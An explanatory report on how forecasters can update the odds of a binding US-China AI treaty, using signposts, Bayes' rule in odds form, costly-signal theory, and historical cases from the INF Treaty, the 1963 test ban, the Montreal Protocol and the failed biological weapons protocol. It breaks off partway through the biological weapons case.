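# Signposts for updating forecasts of an international AI agreement

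## What is being forecast, and how one event should move the odds

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would be a set of rules by which states limit, or jointly govern, the development and use of the most capable AI systems. In December 2026 the leading AI powers had no such agreement with each other. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance in July 2026, when the United Nations (UN) gathered its 193 member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A scientific panel had just warned, in the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), that nobody yet has reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems. Officials, companies and researchers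 who plan around AI need to estimate how likely governments are to bind themselves to an agreement long before the outcome is known.

### The outcome, and the ladder below it

The outcome to forecast is a binding agreement between states that creates legal obligations limiting or governing advanced AI. "Advanced" here means frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agreement's title is a poor guide to whether it is binding, because governments give binding texts many names (convention, protocol, accord) and sometimes give grand names to texts that bind no one. The demanding version of the outcome also requires the United States and China to be parties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, adopted a framework convention on AI in 2024, so the question of whether any states will agree on a binding text about AI is already settled.

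Several kinds of commitment are weaker than a treaty, and they can be ranked by how much freedom of action a government gives up.

The lowest rung is the statement, in which governments declare a shared view. The Pax Silica declaration, an American-led text on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026 and binds none of them. In a dialogue, officials also undertake to meet and talk, as they did in Geneva, with a second session due in New York in May 2027. An incident channel is a standing line on which governments tell each other about accidents or attacks involving AI. It is more demanding than a dialogue because a government that uses it has to disclose something awkward to a rival quickly, but both sides remain free to build what they like. Voluntary commitments are specific promises about conduct, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In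 a domestic example, an American executive order of June 2026 set up a framework in which AI developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing. States could make each other similar promises. The treaty is the top rung, and the only one at which a state that breaks its promise also breaks the law.

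Governments need not climb the ladder in order. They can stay on a low rung for decades, and a low rung can even substitute for a higher one, because a government under pressure to act can point to the dialogue it already has. Some agreements fit the ladder badly. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China had proposed a year earlier. Such an agreement may well place duties on its members, such as paying for a secretariat, without governing AI at all. It would meet the definition only if it, or the organization it creates, set binding rules for advanced AI.

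### Why the United States and China

The first reason for insisting on the United States and China is hardware. Frontier models need enormous amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run them, which comes mostly from specialised chips. According to the United Nations panel, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025 and China hosted 15%. All other countries together hosted 10%, so rules that left out both the United States and China would cover just that 10%.

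These figures are less certain than they look. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found the same 75–15 split in a dataset that runs to March 2025. They estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, though they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They also note that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since companies rent computing power across borders. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in such data as lower bounds because little information about China's computing infrastructure is public.

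Other ways of counting make China's share smaller. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses customs records to put 72% of the compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts by owner and gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes capacity rented abroad and smuggled chips, and the smuggled chips alone may make up roughly a third of all China's compute. China's share is therefore between 5% and 15%, depending on the method, while the American share is above 70% in all of these counts.

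An agreement would probably have to include China, which produced about a third of the world's notable AI models in 2025 despite its small share of the hardware. By the United Nations panel's figures, American institutions produced 59 such models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. It is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing accepting limits that left its nearest competitor free. Third countries have some leverage. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in East Asia makes the chips, and each has 80% or more of the world market for its step. Their governments could help enforce an agreement between the two powers but could hardly replace one.

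### What makes a good signpost

A treaty between rivals takes preparation, some of which outsiders can see. A signpost is an observable event or trend, stated in advance, that should raise or lower the estimated chance of an agreement. Intelligence analysts have long used signposts. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a handbook for American military analysts, recommends them because people who follow one subject for years can miss the significance of small changes.

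A good signpost passes three tests. The first is that it must be observable, meaning that two people who disagree about the prospects for a treaty would still agree on whether the event took place. The same primer warns against questions so broad that the analyst's bias can shape the answer, such as a request for "the status" of Russia's air defences. "Both governments publish a joint text that names a method for testing AI models" is therefore a better signpost than "American and Chinese relations on AI improve", which is too broad in the same way.

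The forecaster must also write down a date for each signpost beforehand. Without one, enthusiasts and sceptics can always find something in the week's news that seems to confirm their view of whether a treaty is coming.

A signpost must also be more likely in one future than in the other. Heuer (1999) calls this property diagnosticity in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a manual published by the CIA. For example, a high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness, because many illnesses cause it. Heuer also uses invented evidence to work through whether Iraq would retaliate after American forces bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets no weight, since he might promise restraint and then strike, or threaten and do nothing. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do get weight, because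 they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack than if it is not. By the same reasoning, acts that a government without serious intentions would be unwilling to copy are usually better signposts than speeches.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Heuer suggests that analysts can put numbers on this comparison by asking, for each hypothesis in turn, how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule turns the answers into a new estimate. It is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

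**new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the chance of an agreement against the chance of none, as estimated before the event. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if an agreement is coming, divided by its probability if none is. In symbols, with T for a treaty and E for the event:

P(T | E) / P(no T | E) = [P(T) / P(no T)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | no T)]

The rule follows from the probabilities of two cases. The chance that a treaty is coming and the event happens is P(T) × P(E | T). The chance that no treaty is coming and the event happens anyway is P(no T) × P(E | no T). Once the event has happened, these are the only two cases left, so dividing the first probability by the second gives the updated odds of a treaty.

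In an example with illustrative numbers, a forecaster puts the chance of a treaty by the end of 2030 at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. The forecaster judges that a signpost event has a 60% chance of happening next year if a treaty is coming and a 20% chance if none is. The likelihood ratio is 60/20 = 3. If the event happens, the odds become 3 to 19, and the estimate rises to 3/22, about 14%. If the year ends without the event, the likelihood ratio uses the chances of it not happening, 40/80 = 0.5. The odds then fall to 1 to 38, and the estimate falls to about 2.6%.

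Readers can check this by counting. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, 50 contain a treaty. The event occurs in 30 of those 50 and in 190 of the other 950, so 30 of the 220 futures with the event have a treaty, or 14%. Of the 780 futures without the event, 20 have a treaty, or 2.6%.

The event had a 22% chance of happening, which would raise the estimate, and a 78% chance of not happening, which would lower it. Weighted by those chances, the two possible new estimates average out at the original 5%. A forecaster therefore cannot expect in advance to become more optimistic, and anyone who feels sure that next year's news will raise the estimate should raise it now.

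### Drama, silence and deadlines

How far an event should move the odds depends on how much more likely the event is in a future with an agreement than in one without, not on its size. The same test applies to a presidential summit and a technical annex. The table compares the signpost above with two more invented ones, all starting from 5%.

| Illustrative signpost | Probability if a treaty is coming | Probability if none is | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it does not |
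|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 60% | 20% | 14% | 2.6% |
| Leaders meet and call for safe AI | 90% | 80% | 5.6% | 2.6% |
| Each side admits the other's inspectors to a data centre for a trial | 20% | 2% | 34% | 4.1% |

The leaders' meeting would get front-page coverage but move the estimate by about half a percentage point, because leaders hold such meetings whether or not they intend to sign anything. The inspectors' visit might get a paragraph in the trade press, but it would multiply the odds by ten. The Geneva dialogue was largely a real example of the first kind of event. It was the first international AI forum in which every UN member state had a seat, but the General Assembly had already created it by resolution, so it was close to certain to take place whether or not an agreement was coming. Who attended was probably more informative. The United States took part at working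 level, through a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The last column of the table matters as much as the one before it, because an expected event moves the estimate more when it fails to happen than when it happens. If the leaders' meeting does not take place, the estimate halves, as in the worked example, whereas the meeting itself would barely have raised it. Heuer illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story in which the vital clue is a dog that did not bark, and notes that when analysts weigh the chance of an attack, the preparations an enemy has not made may matter more than the ones it has. The G7 summit of large advanced economies at Évian in June 2026 is a small example. France's invitation to the heads of AI companies was new and easy to notice. It was easier to miss that the leaders' texts left out the Hiroshima AI Process, the group's own framework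 for voluntary reporting by AI developers, which had been updated only the month before.

When governments can act in secret, the lack of an announcement is much weaker evidence, but a confirmed event counts as much as before. Suppose that outsiders would learn of the event in the worked example only half the time in either future. Their chances of seeing it would fall to 30% and 10%, so the ratio if they see it is still 3. But the ratio if they see nothing moves from 0.5 to 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, and the estimate falls only to 3.9%. A forecaster also cannot simply multiply the ratios for a string of disappointments, since several may share one cause.

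The treaty forecast also needs a deadline for any of this to work. If the claim is only that the two powers will reach an agreement some day, no failure can count against it, because they could always reach one later. A probability is also meaningless without a date. A steady chance of 1% a year comes to just under 5% over five years and about 18% over twenty, so two forecasters who give those figures may actually agree. They should also say whether they mean the date the treaty is signed or the date it takes legal force, which can be years apart.

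How much a period without talks should lower the odds also depends on the forecast's deadline. For a treaty to bind both governments by the end of 2028, negotiators would almost certainly have to be working on a text during 2027. A year without talks in 2027 would therefore come close to ruling out a treaty by that deadline, but it would barely change a forecast for 2040.

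## Telling costly signals from cheap talk

Much of the evidence about a future AI agreement will be what governments say and do when they know other governments are watching. A government has reason to show interest in an agreement whether it wants one or only wants the benefits of seeming to, such as a rival's slower pace or better press coverage. Signalling theory, which economists and political scientists developed during the Cold War, deals with how an observer can tell these two kinds of government apart.

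### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, drew an early version of the distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals that a government can send "on the cheap" from indices, which are behaviour too costly or too much a part of the government's character to fake. For example, an ambassador's assurance that troops will leave a border is a cheap signal, but the army hiring railway wagons to move them is an index.

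Cheap talk is a statement that a speaker can make without giving anything up, whether or not it is sincere. It can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In the model, the sender in effect divides the possible facts into bands and reveals only which band the truth lies in. The talk becomes more informative as the two sides' interests grow more alike.

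An example with invented numbers shows why. A government knows how dangerous a new AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and its rival considers every value equally likely. The government wants the rival to respond as if the danger were 10 points higher than it is, and each side cares only about how far the rival's response is from the one it wants. The rival can't trust an exact figure, because the government would inflate it. But it can trust a choice between "mild" (below 30) and "serious" (above 30), and it will treat these as dangers of 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the danger is exactly 30, the government wants a response of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore does best by saying "mild" when the danger is below 30 and "serious" when it is above. If the government wanted to add 25 points or more, no dividing line would work, and the rival should ignore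 what it says.

### Four ways to make a signal costly

When interests diverge that far, an honest government needs a signal that a lying one would be less willing to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer later if they break their word. For instance, a prime minister who publicly promises parliament to defend an ally can expect voters to punish a retreat, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. Leaders sink costs when they bear them immediately, whatever they do afterwards, as when a government fortifies a disputed border.

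Bluffing is not worthwhile in the pure form of either model. According to *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, it can be worthwhile when one act combines the mechanisms of both models. Mobilising an army does this because it costs money now and also makes a later fight easier to win.

Later work added two more mechanisms, installment costs and reducible costs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) illustrates them with examples from the political scientist Quek. Installment costs are future costs that the sender must pay whatever it does, such as the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory. The sender pays reducible costs up front and recovers some of the money if it keeps its word. For example, a government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters gets a return on them only if it fights.

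Most of these examples concern threats, but an arms agreement also requires each side to reassure the other that its trust will not be exploited. Kydd (2000) showed that costly signals can provide this reassurance if trustworthy governments are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. For example, a government that withdraws troops from a tense border gives up some protection. It might take that risk for a lasting peace, but is unlikely to if it plans to attack next year.

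### When a signal separates

The logic fits in one line. Let G<sub>S</sub> be what a sincere government gains if its rival believes the signal, G<sub>I</sub> what an insincere one gains, and c the cost of sending it. The signal separates them when:

**G<sub>I</sub> < c < G<sub>S</sub>**

If the two kinds of government gain 4 and 10, a signal that costs 6 works because only the government that gains 10 sends it. At a cost of 2 both kinds send it, and at 12 neither does. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, write that optimists about reassurance hope for a signal "costly enough to be credible, but not too costly to risk sending". An honest government need not bear the cost. Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a pure hand-tying promise costs nothing to a government that keeps it.

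In practice, signals do not perfectly separate sincere governments from insincere ones. Suppose every sincere government would send a given signal and a share q of insincere ones would send it too. The likelihood ratio for sincerity is 1/q. Pure cheap talk has a q of 1 and a ratio of 1, so it should not move the estimate. If a quarter of insincere governments would send the signal, the ratio is 4, which raises a 5% estimate of sincerity to 17%.

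However, that 17% would be the chance that the government is sincere, and sincere governments often fail to agree. Suppose an agreement requires sincerity, but the government is also sincere in 40% of the futures without an agreement. If q is one quarter, the signal appears in every future with an agreement and in 55% of the others (the 40%, plus a quarter of the remaining 60%). The ratio for an agreement is then 1/0.55, or about 1.8, which raises a 5% estimate to only 9%.

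Some sincere governments will also withhold the signal. Yoder argues that this is common in reassurance, because a government that cuts its forces exposes itself to third parties even if it has no aggressive aims. If only half of sincere governments send the signal, its ratio for sincerity drops from 4 to 2. Silence also becomes weaker evidence against sincerity, with a ratio of 0.67. It would rule sincerity out only if every sincere government sent the signal.

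### The Soviet test moratorium and the INF Treaty

On 28 July 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wrote to President Reagan proposing that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. The next day he announced that the Soviet Union would stop on its own for five months, starting on the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Reagan declined to join and instead offered to let a Soviet team watch an American test in Nevada. He argued that the United States lagged behind in perfecting its weapons, NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* reported that August.

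Washington had expected something like this. In an early 1985 assessment, the CIA predicted that Soviet efforts that year would centre on public diplomacy aimed at turning European allies and American opinion against new American weapons. In the model's terms, q was high. The halt also seemed to require little sacrifice. In a draft reply to Gorbachev, preserved in the Reagan Library's *1985 Correspondence* file, American officials noted that the Soviet Union had apparently sped up and completed its essential tests for 1985 before stopping. The Heritage Foundation made the same complaint publicly in *The Nuclear Test Resolution*.

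Gorbachev could also resume nuclear testing whenever he wanted. The White House recalled in a statement of 19 December 1985, reproduced by the Reagan Library, that the Soviet Union had broken an earlier moratorium with some 40 explosions in a few weeks. If every Soviet leader who wanted a treaty would have announced the halt, and four in five of those with no interest in one would have done the same, the announcement's likelihood ratio was only 1.25.

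The draft reply proposed confidential talks on how to verify limits on testing. This was a better test of Soviet intentions, because a government that wanted only propaganda would gain little from talks held in private. The reasoning in a covering memorandum for Reagan was that the talks might break the deadlock if the Soviets were genuinely interested, and that the United States would have a stronger public position if Gorbachev refused even to discuss the matter.

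Gorbachev's position on verification was discouraging at first. He wrote to Reagan in September that further tests, even with "somebody's observers" present, would be the same arms race. In December he offered to admit American inspectors to settle questions about cheating if the United States stopped testing too. Soviet governments had refused such visits for 25 years, and Time, which called the testing freeze "rather self-serving", reported that the administration suddenly began to listen. The White House still refused to join the halt, saying that the United States needed tests to keep its deterrent reliable, an objection that did not depend on whether Gorbachev was sincere.

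The moratorium became a greater burden as Gorbachev renewed it, and by August 1986 he had extended it to the end of the year. American government analysts of the Soviet media, in a report in the Reagan Library's *USSR – Gorbachev Speeches* file, judged that he was playing mainly to Reagan's Western critics. But they also found signs of unease at home. A spokesman for the Soviet General Staff had said that a side that stops testing falls significantly behind, and a well-known commentator doubted that "our military comrades" were happy. An insincere government would have had less reason to keep bearing these installment costs than to announce the halt in the first place.

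Many officials were unmoved. The CIA (1986) had judged in April that economic strain alone would not bring substantial Soviet concessions on arms control. In August, Jack Matlock called the moratorium the centrepiece of a "propaganda offensive" and saw nothing new on verification (*Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff*). Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, added by hand, "Moratorium on unrealistic proposals." Matlock did write that Gorbachev could show he meant what he said by accepting American proposals for better verification and ratifying two treaties on nuclear testing from the 1970s.

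The stronger evidence was the Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections. At a European security conference in Stockholm in September 1986, it agreed to on-site inspections of military activities on its territory, with no right of refusal. It resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, but on 8 December that year Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, who edited a scholarly volume on the treaty, call it a decisive step towards ending the Cold War. Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and American inspectors were stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, near the Urals.

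A government that admits inspectors loses some secrecy, and if it is cheating, it also risks exposure. If every sincere government would have accepted such terms, but only one insincere government in ten, then acceptance was 10 times as likely from a sincere government. The lopsided cuts also fit Yoder's argument that an arms control agreement is a credible sign of good intentions only if it favours the other side. Otherwise a hostile government would sign it for its own advantage.

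The sceptics of 1985 were right about the moratorium, which did not produce a test ban. But anyone who concluded from it that Gorbachev wanted no agreements was proved wrong within about two years. An empty gesture is weak evidence of whether a government wants a treaty, because governments make such gestures whether or not they want one.

### Costly signals about AI

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. The table pairs some of its examples with reasons a government with no interest in an agreement might do the same.

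| Mechanism | Example from CSET | Why an insincere government might copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Public commitment to test and evaluate AI models | It can drop the commitment if nobody will punish it |
| Sunk costs | Large investments in testing facilities | The facilities also serve its own developers |
| Installment costs | Accounting for the use of AI chips in data centres | It can keep the accounts to itself |
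| Reducible costs | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | Such models are useful without any agreement |

Much of this spending is therefore less costly than it looks, because the relevant cost is what remains after subtracting whatever the government would gain anyway. A national testing laboratory, for example, may pay for itself. Chip accounts become a far stronger signal once a rival's inspectors can check them, as they could check the gates at Votkinsk. CSET notes that such openness conflicts with privacy and security. It also treats companies' announcements as signals, but warns that companies may assess costs differently from governments.

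Patell and Guest argue that no amount of spending would convince rivals of the United States that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A restrained America and an aggressive one would both pay to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would pay more because it would also gain the chance to dominate later. G<sub>I</sub> is then larger than G<sub>S</sub>, so any cost that would deter an aggressive America from sending the signal would also deter a restrained one. Patell and Guest find signals that penalise only misuse more promising. For example, the United States could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Even those penalties might be too small compared with the gains from domination, and a government's aims can change with its leaders or its power.

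Patell and Guest stress that such a decisive advantage may never be possible, and that reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that it is. But a milder version of the problem applies to any country whose relative power is growing. In Yoder's example, cooperation helped China avoid containment as it grew in the early 2000s, so American observers could not tell whether it would stay cooperative once it was strong. A government that expects to pull ahead in AI has the same motive to cooperate in the meantime, so its goodwill today deserves less weight than its consent to limits that would bind it later.

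### Weak audiences, useful talk and voters at home

Audience costs are central to the idea of tying hands, but there is little evidence for them. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard, in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), looked for them in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually avoided unambiguous threats, and the public cared more about the substance of policy than about whether it matched leaders' earlier statements.

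Promises of restraint may be even weaker signals. Yoder observes that hawkish voters have little reason to punish a leader who withdraws a concession to an adversary, and cites experiments in which audience costs were smaller for assurances than for threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025) that found audience costs can make assurances credible. On balance, a public promise about AI should count as close to cheap talk unless a specific actor could punish the leader for breaking it, such as a legislature that controls the budget or an ally that could turn to other partners.

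Talk deserves more weight where interests overlap. Two governments that both fear mistaking an AI accident for an attack can agree by talk alone on whom to call and what to report, since neither gains by misleading the other about these details. Adversaries can also learn from each other's statements. In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), a threatened state can respond by arming, finding new allies or striking first, and costless statements can then change what each side believes about the other's intentions. How much a statement reveals therefore depends on its subject. A joint call for an incident channel may be good evidence that the channel will be set up but poor evidence about limits on frontier models, because each side would like the other to stop first.

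Many statements that look like diplomacy are meant for voters. An official who tells a worried public that AI must stay under human control would probably say so whether or not a treaty was in prospect. Harsh words are also unreliable signals, because governments about to bargain often exaggerate their differences to get better terms. Statements that powerful people at home dislike are more telling. In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examined nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and concluded that American officials believed them when Soviet leaders had put their own position at risk, for example by defying the military. The test moratorium, which is not among the nine, fits this theory poorly, because Matlock still considered it propaganda even though American analysts noticed the military's discontent.

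### A checklist

These questions help to estimate q, the share of insincere governments that would do the same:

1. What would the act cost a government that wanted no agreement, after subtracting the benefits it would get anyway?
2. How quickly and quietly could the government reverse it? A leader can end a moratorium with one order but cannot easily rebuild a destroyed missile force.
3. Is the government seeking publicity, and does it do the same work in private? A public promise can tie a leader's hands, but confidential talks on technical details offer little to a propagandist.
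4. Do both sides' readouts, their own published accounts of a meeting, describe the same commitment? If only one government mentions it, it may be no more than that government's hope.
5. Has the government taken the next step by a date that the forecaster wrote down beforehand? For Matlock in 1986 that step was verification, and Gorbachev took it at Stockholm within weeks, though for troops rather than nuclear tests.

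## What preceded the 1963 test ban, the 1987 ozone protocol and a failed weapons inspection treaty

Even a signal that is hard to fake helps a forecaster only if it appears well before the outcome. Three past negotiations suggest how much warning to expect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned most kinds of nuclear test. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of gases that destroy the ozone layer. In 2001 the United States rejected a treaty on inspections for biological weapons after more than six years of talks. This section describes what an informed outsider could have seen two years, one year and three months before each negotiation ended.

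### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963

The Soviet Union first proposed an end to nuclear tests in 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that the West was bound to refuse. Serious work began in the summer of 1958, when scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to study whether a country could test in secret. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tons of TNT) and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after the experts finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year, and by November all three nuclear powers had stopped testing.

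The experts had not settled who would staff the posts or who could order an inspection. Inspections mattered because small underground explosions and small earthquakes look much alike on a seismograph. In the early 1960s American officials usually asked for 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union, enough to sample a fifth of the tremors that instruments could not identify, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random, 20 visits would give a 20% chance of reaching the site of any one secret test. The three visits that Moscow was usually willing to discuss would give a 3% chance.

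**Two years before the test ban,** in August 1961, the outlook was poor. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had told President Kennedy in June that a test ban must be part of general and complete disarmament. On 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and the United States followed two weeks later. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests alone, without inspectors, but Khrushchev rejected it within a week.

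**One year before** the 1963 test ban, the three-power talks had broken down and both sides were testing in the atmosphere again. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. On 27 August, the United States and Britain offered Moscow two drafts, one banning all tests and requiring inspections, the other banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Soviet Union quickly rejected both, although the second was in substance the treaty it would sign less than a year later.

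**Three months before the test ban,** the public signs were still bad. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and in December Khrushchev had accepted the principle of inspections. But he offered only two or three a year, while the Americans asked for eight to ten and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add even one to his offer. When a reporter asked on 8 May whether the prospects were zero, Kennedy replied, "I'm not hopeful, I'm not hopeful," and predicted another round of testing (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). The best evidence that a treaty was possible was in secret letters between the American, British and Soviet leaders about sending senior envoys to Moscow.

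The test ban then went from announced talks to a signed treaty in eight weeks. Kennedy announced the Moscow talks on 10 June and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The Press' *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963) reported that Craig Hosmer, a Republican congressman, predicted the talks would "prove fruitless". On 2 July Khrushchev endorsed a ban that excluded underground tests. The negotiators met on 15 July and finished in ten days, and their governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

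The hotline, a teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, came between the speech and the treaty. Both governments had included better communications in their 1962 disarmament plans, but the Soviet Union would not separate the idea from the rest of its programme, according to the official history printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963). After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States proposed the link as a separate measure, and the two countries signed on 20 June. A forecaster who had already counted the crisis and the announcement of the Moscow talks should have raised the probability of a treaty only slightly for the hotline itself, since it had much the same causes. Moscow's willingness to take one item out of a package was more useful evidence. It did so again in July, when it let its proposed non-aggression pact between the two military blocs drop out of the test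 ban negotiations.

### How inspections decided what the treaty banned

Khrushchev had reason to refuse inspectors even if he never meant to cheat. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". No number of inspections could fully satisfy both governments, so the negotiators left underground tests, which required inspections, out of the 1963 treaty.

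The scope of the 1963 test ban closely matched what each side could observe from outside the other's territory. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the treaty banned tests in the three environments where both sides thought their existing detection systems were good enough. Underground tests stayed legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, where other governments could find it. The ban also covered peaceful nuclear explosions, because nobody could reliably tell them from weapons tests without extra controls.

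Kennedy promised an aggressive programme of underground testing to win over the American military chiefs, whose opposition could have led the Senate to reject the narrower treaty. Underground tests continued for three more decades. A forecaster in May 1963 would have been right to predict that there would be no comprehensive test ban, but a forecast of no test ban at all would have been wrong within three months.

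### The Montreal Protocol, September 1987

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. European governments did not follow, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Public interest then faded, partly because scientific reports in the early 1980s lowered the expected ozone loss to between 2% and 4%.

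**Two years before the ozone protocol,** in September 1985, an outsider could already see that negotiations had a forum and a deadline. In March, governments had adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate but did not limit any gas. A separate resolution authorised the UN's environment programme to reopen talks and aim for a binding protocol in 1987. Central College's *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), which draws on a book by the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, notes that European industry opposed this plan and many governments were unenthusiastic. In May, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Its cause was still in dispute, and Benedick dates the proof that CFCs were responsible to March 1988, six months after the protocol was signed.

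**One year before,** preparations were well under way. The US government had appointed Benedick that summer, experts had met at a UN workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, and the World Meteorological Organization had published a large international assessment of the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that it would support international limits. Formal negotiations began in December.

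Three months before the ozone protocol was signed, some kind of agreement looked likely, but its strength was uncertain. *Stratospheric Ozone Status* (Bledsoe, 1987), a White House memorandum from May 1987, reported that the signing was scheduled for September but that American agencies still held "somewhat differing positions". European producers would accept a limit only if it left room for growth. On 16 September, 24 states signed a protocol that froze CFC production and then aimed to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

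### Why DuPont changed its position

When the 1987 ozone protocol was signed, DuPont knew which chemicals were promising replacements for CFCs but did not yet have a product. In support of the popular explanation that it already had a replacement to sell, Dialogue Earth points out that the company patented a process for making HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980 and later spoke of a "billion-pound market". But Ted Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone treaties, argues in comments reproduced in *Lost in Ozone Again* (2011) that the crucial technical advances all came after governments had decided to halve CFCs. DuPont's own statements support him on timing. In September 1986 the company estimated that it would need roughly five years to bring alternatives to market in volume. A year later, just after the signing, a spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times (*46 Nations Agree on Pact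 to Protect Ozone Layer*) that it would take five to seven.

Maxwell and Briscoe give more weight to the profit DuPont could expect later. CFCs earned little, partly because the aerosol ban had left American factories with too much capacity. The alternatives would sell for five to ten times as much, but customers would not pay that while the cheaper CFCs remained available, so only governments could create a market for the alternatives.

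But this was equally true in the early 1980s, when DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives, so profit alone does not explain why it acted in 1986. By then the ozone hole had revived public concern, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that only an immediate cut of 85% would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. An internal review that began in June 1986 also found that continued growth in production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

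The threat of American regulation, which the new science had made credible, probably best explains the timing of the change. The prospect of profit explains why the change was bearable. DuPont's modest aims also fit this account. It asked for a limit on emissions and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years over the EPA's 10. Even after the signing, its spokeswoman said the treaty's cuts were unnecessary.

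The announcement was a weaker signpost than it looked. A company that expects strict rules at home has a reason to call for international ones whether or not a treaty is coming, because its foreign competitors would have to obey them and the talks might delay the domestic rules. DuPont's decision in 1986 to restart research on alternatives, described in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005), was better evidence, because the company would lose much of the money it spent if CFCs stayed cheap and legal. But the research also prepared DuPont for American rules, and the heaviest spending that Falkner reports, more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989, came after the treaty.

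### The inspection protocol that failed, July 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlaws biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would require governments to declare relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected cheating.

**Two years before** the talks failed, in July 1999, the negotiators were meeting several times a year and had been working from a single draft since 1997. Experts from the member states had earlier studied possible ways to verify compliance and reported favourably on them. **One year before,** the talks were still making progress, although the draft was full of square brackets marking disagreements. **Three months before,** in April 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had just issued a complete compromise text, which the members could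 adopt at a conference in November. When the talks resumed on 23 July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states supported his text as the basis for a decision.

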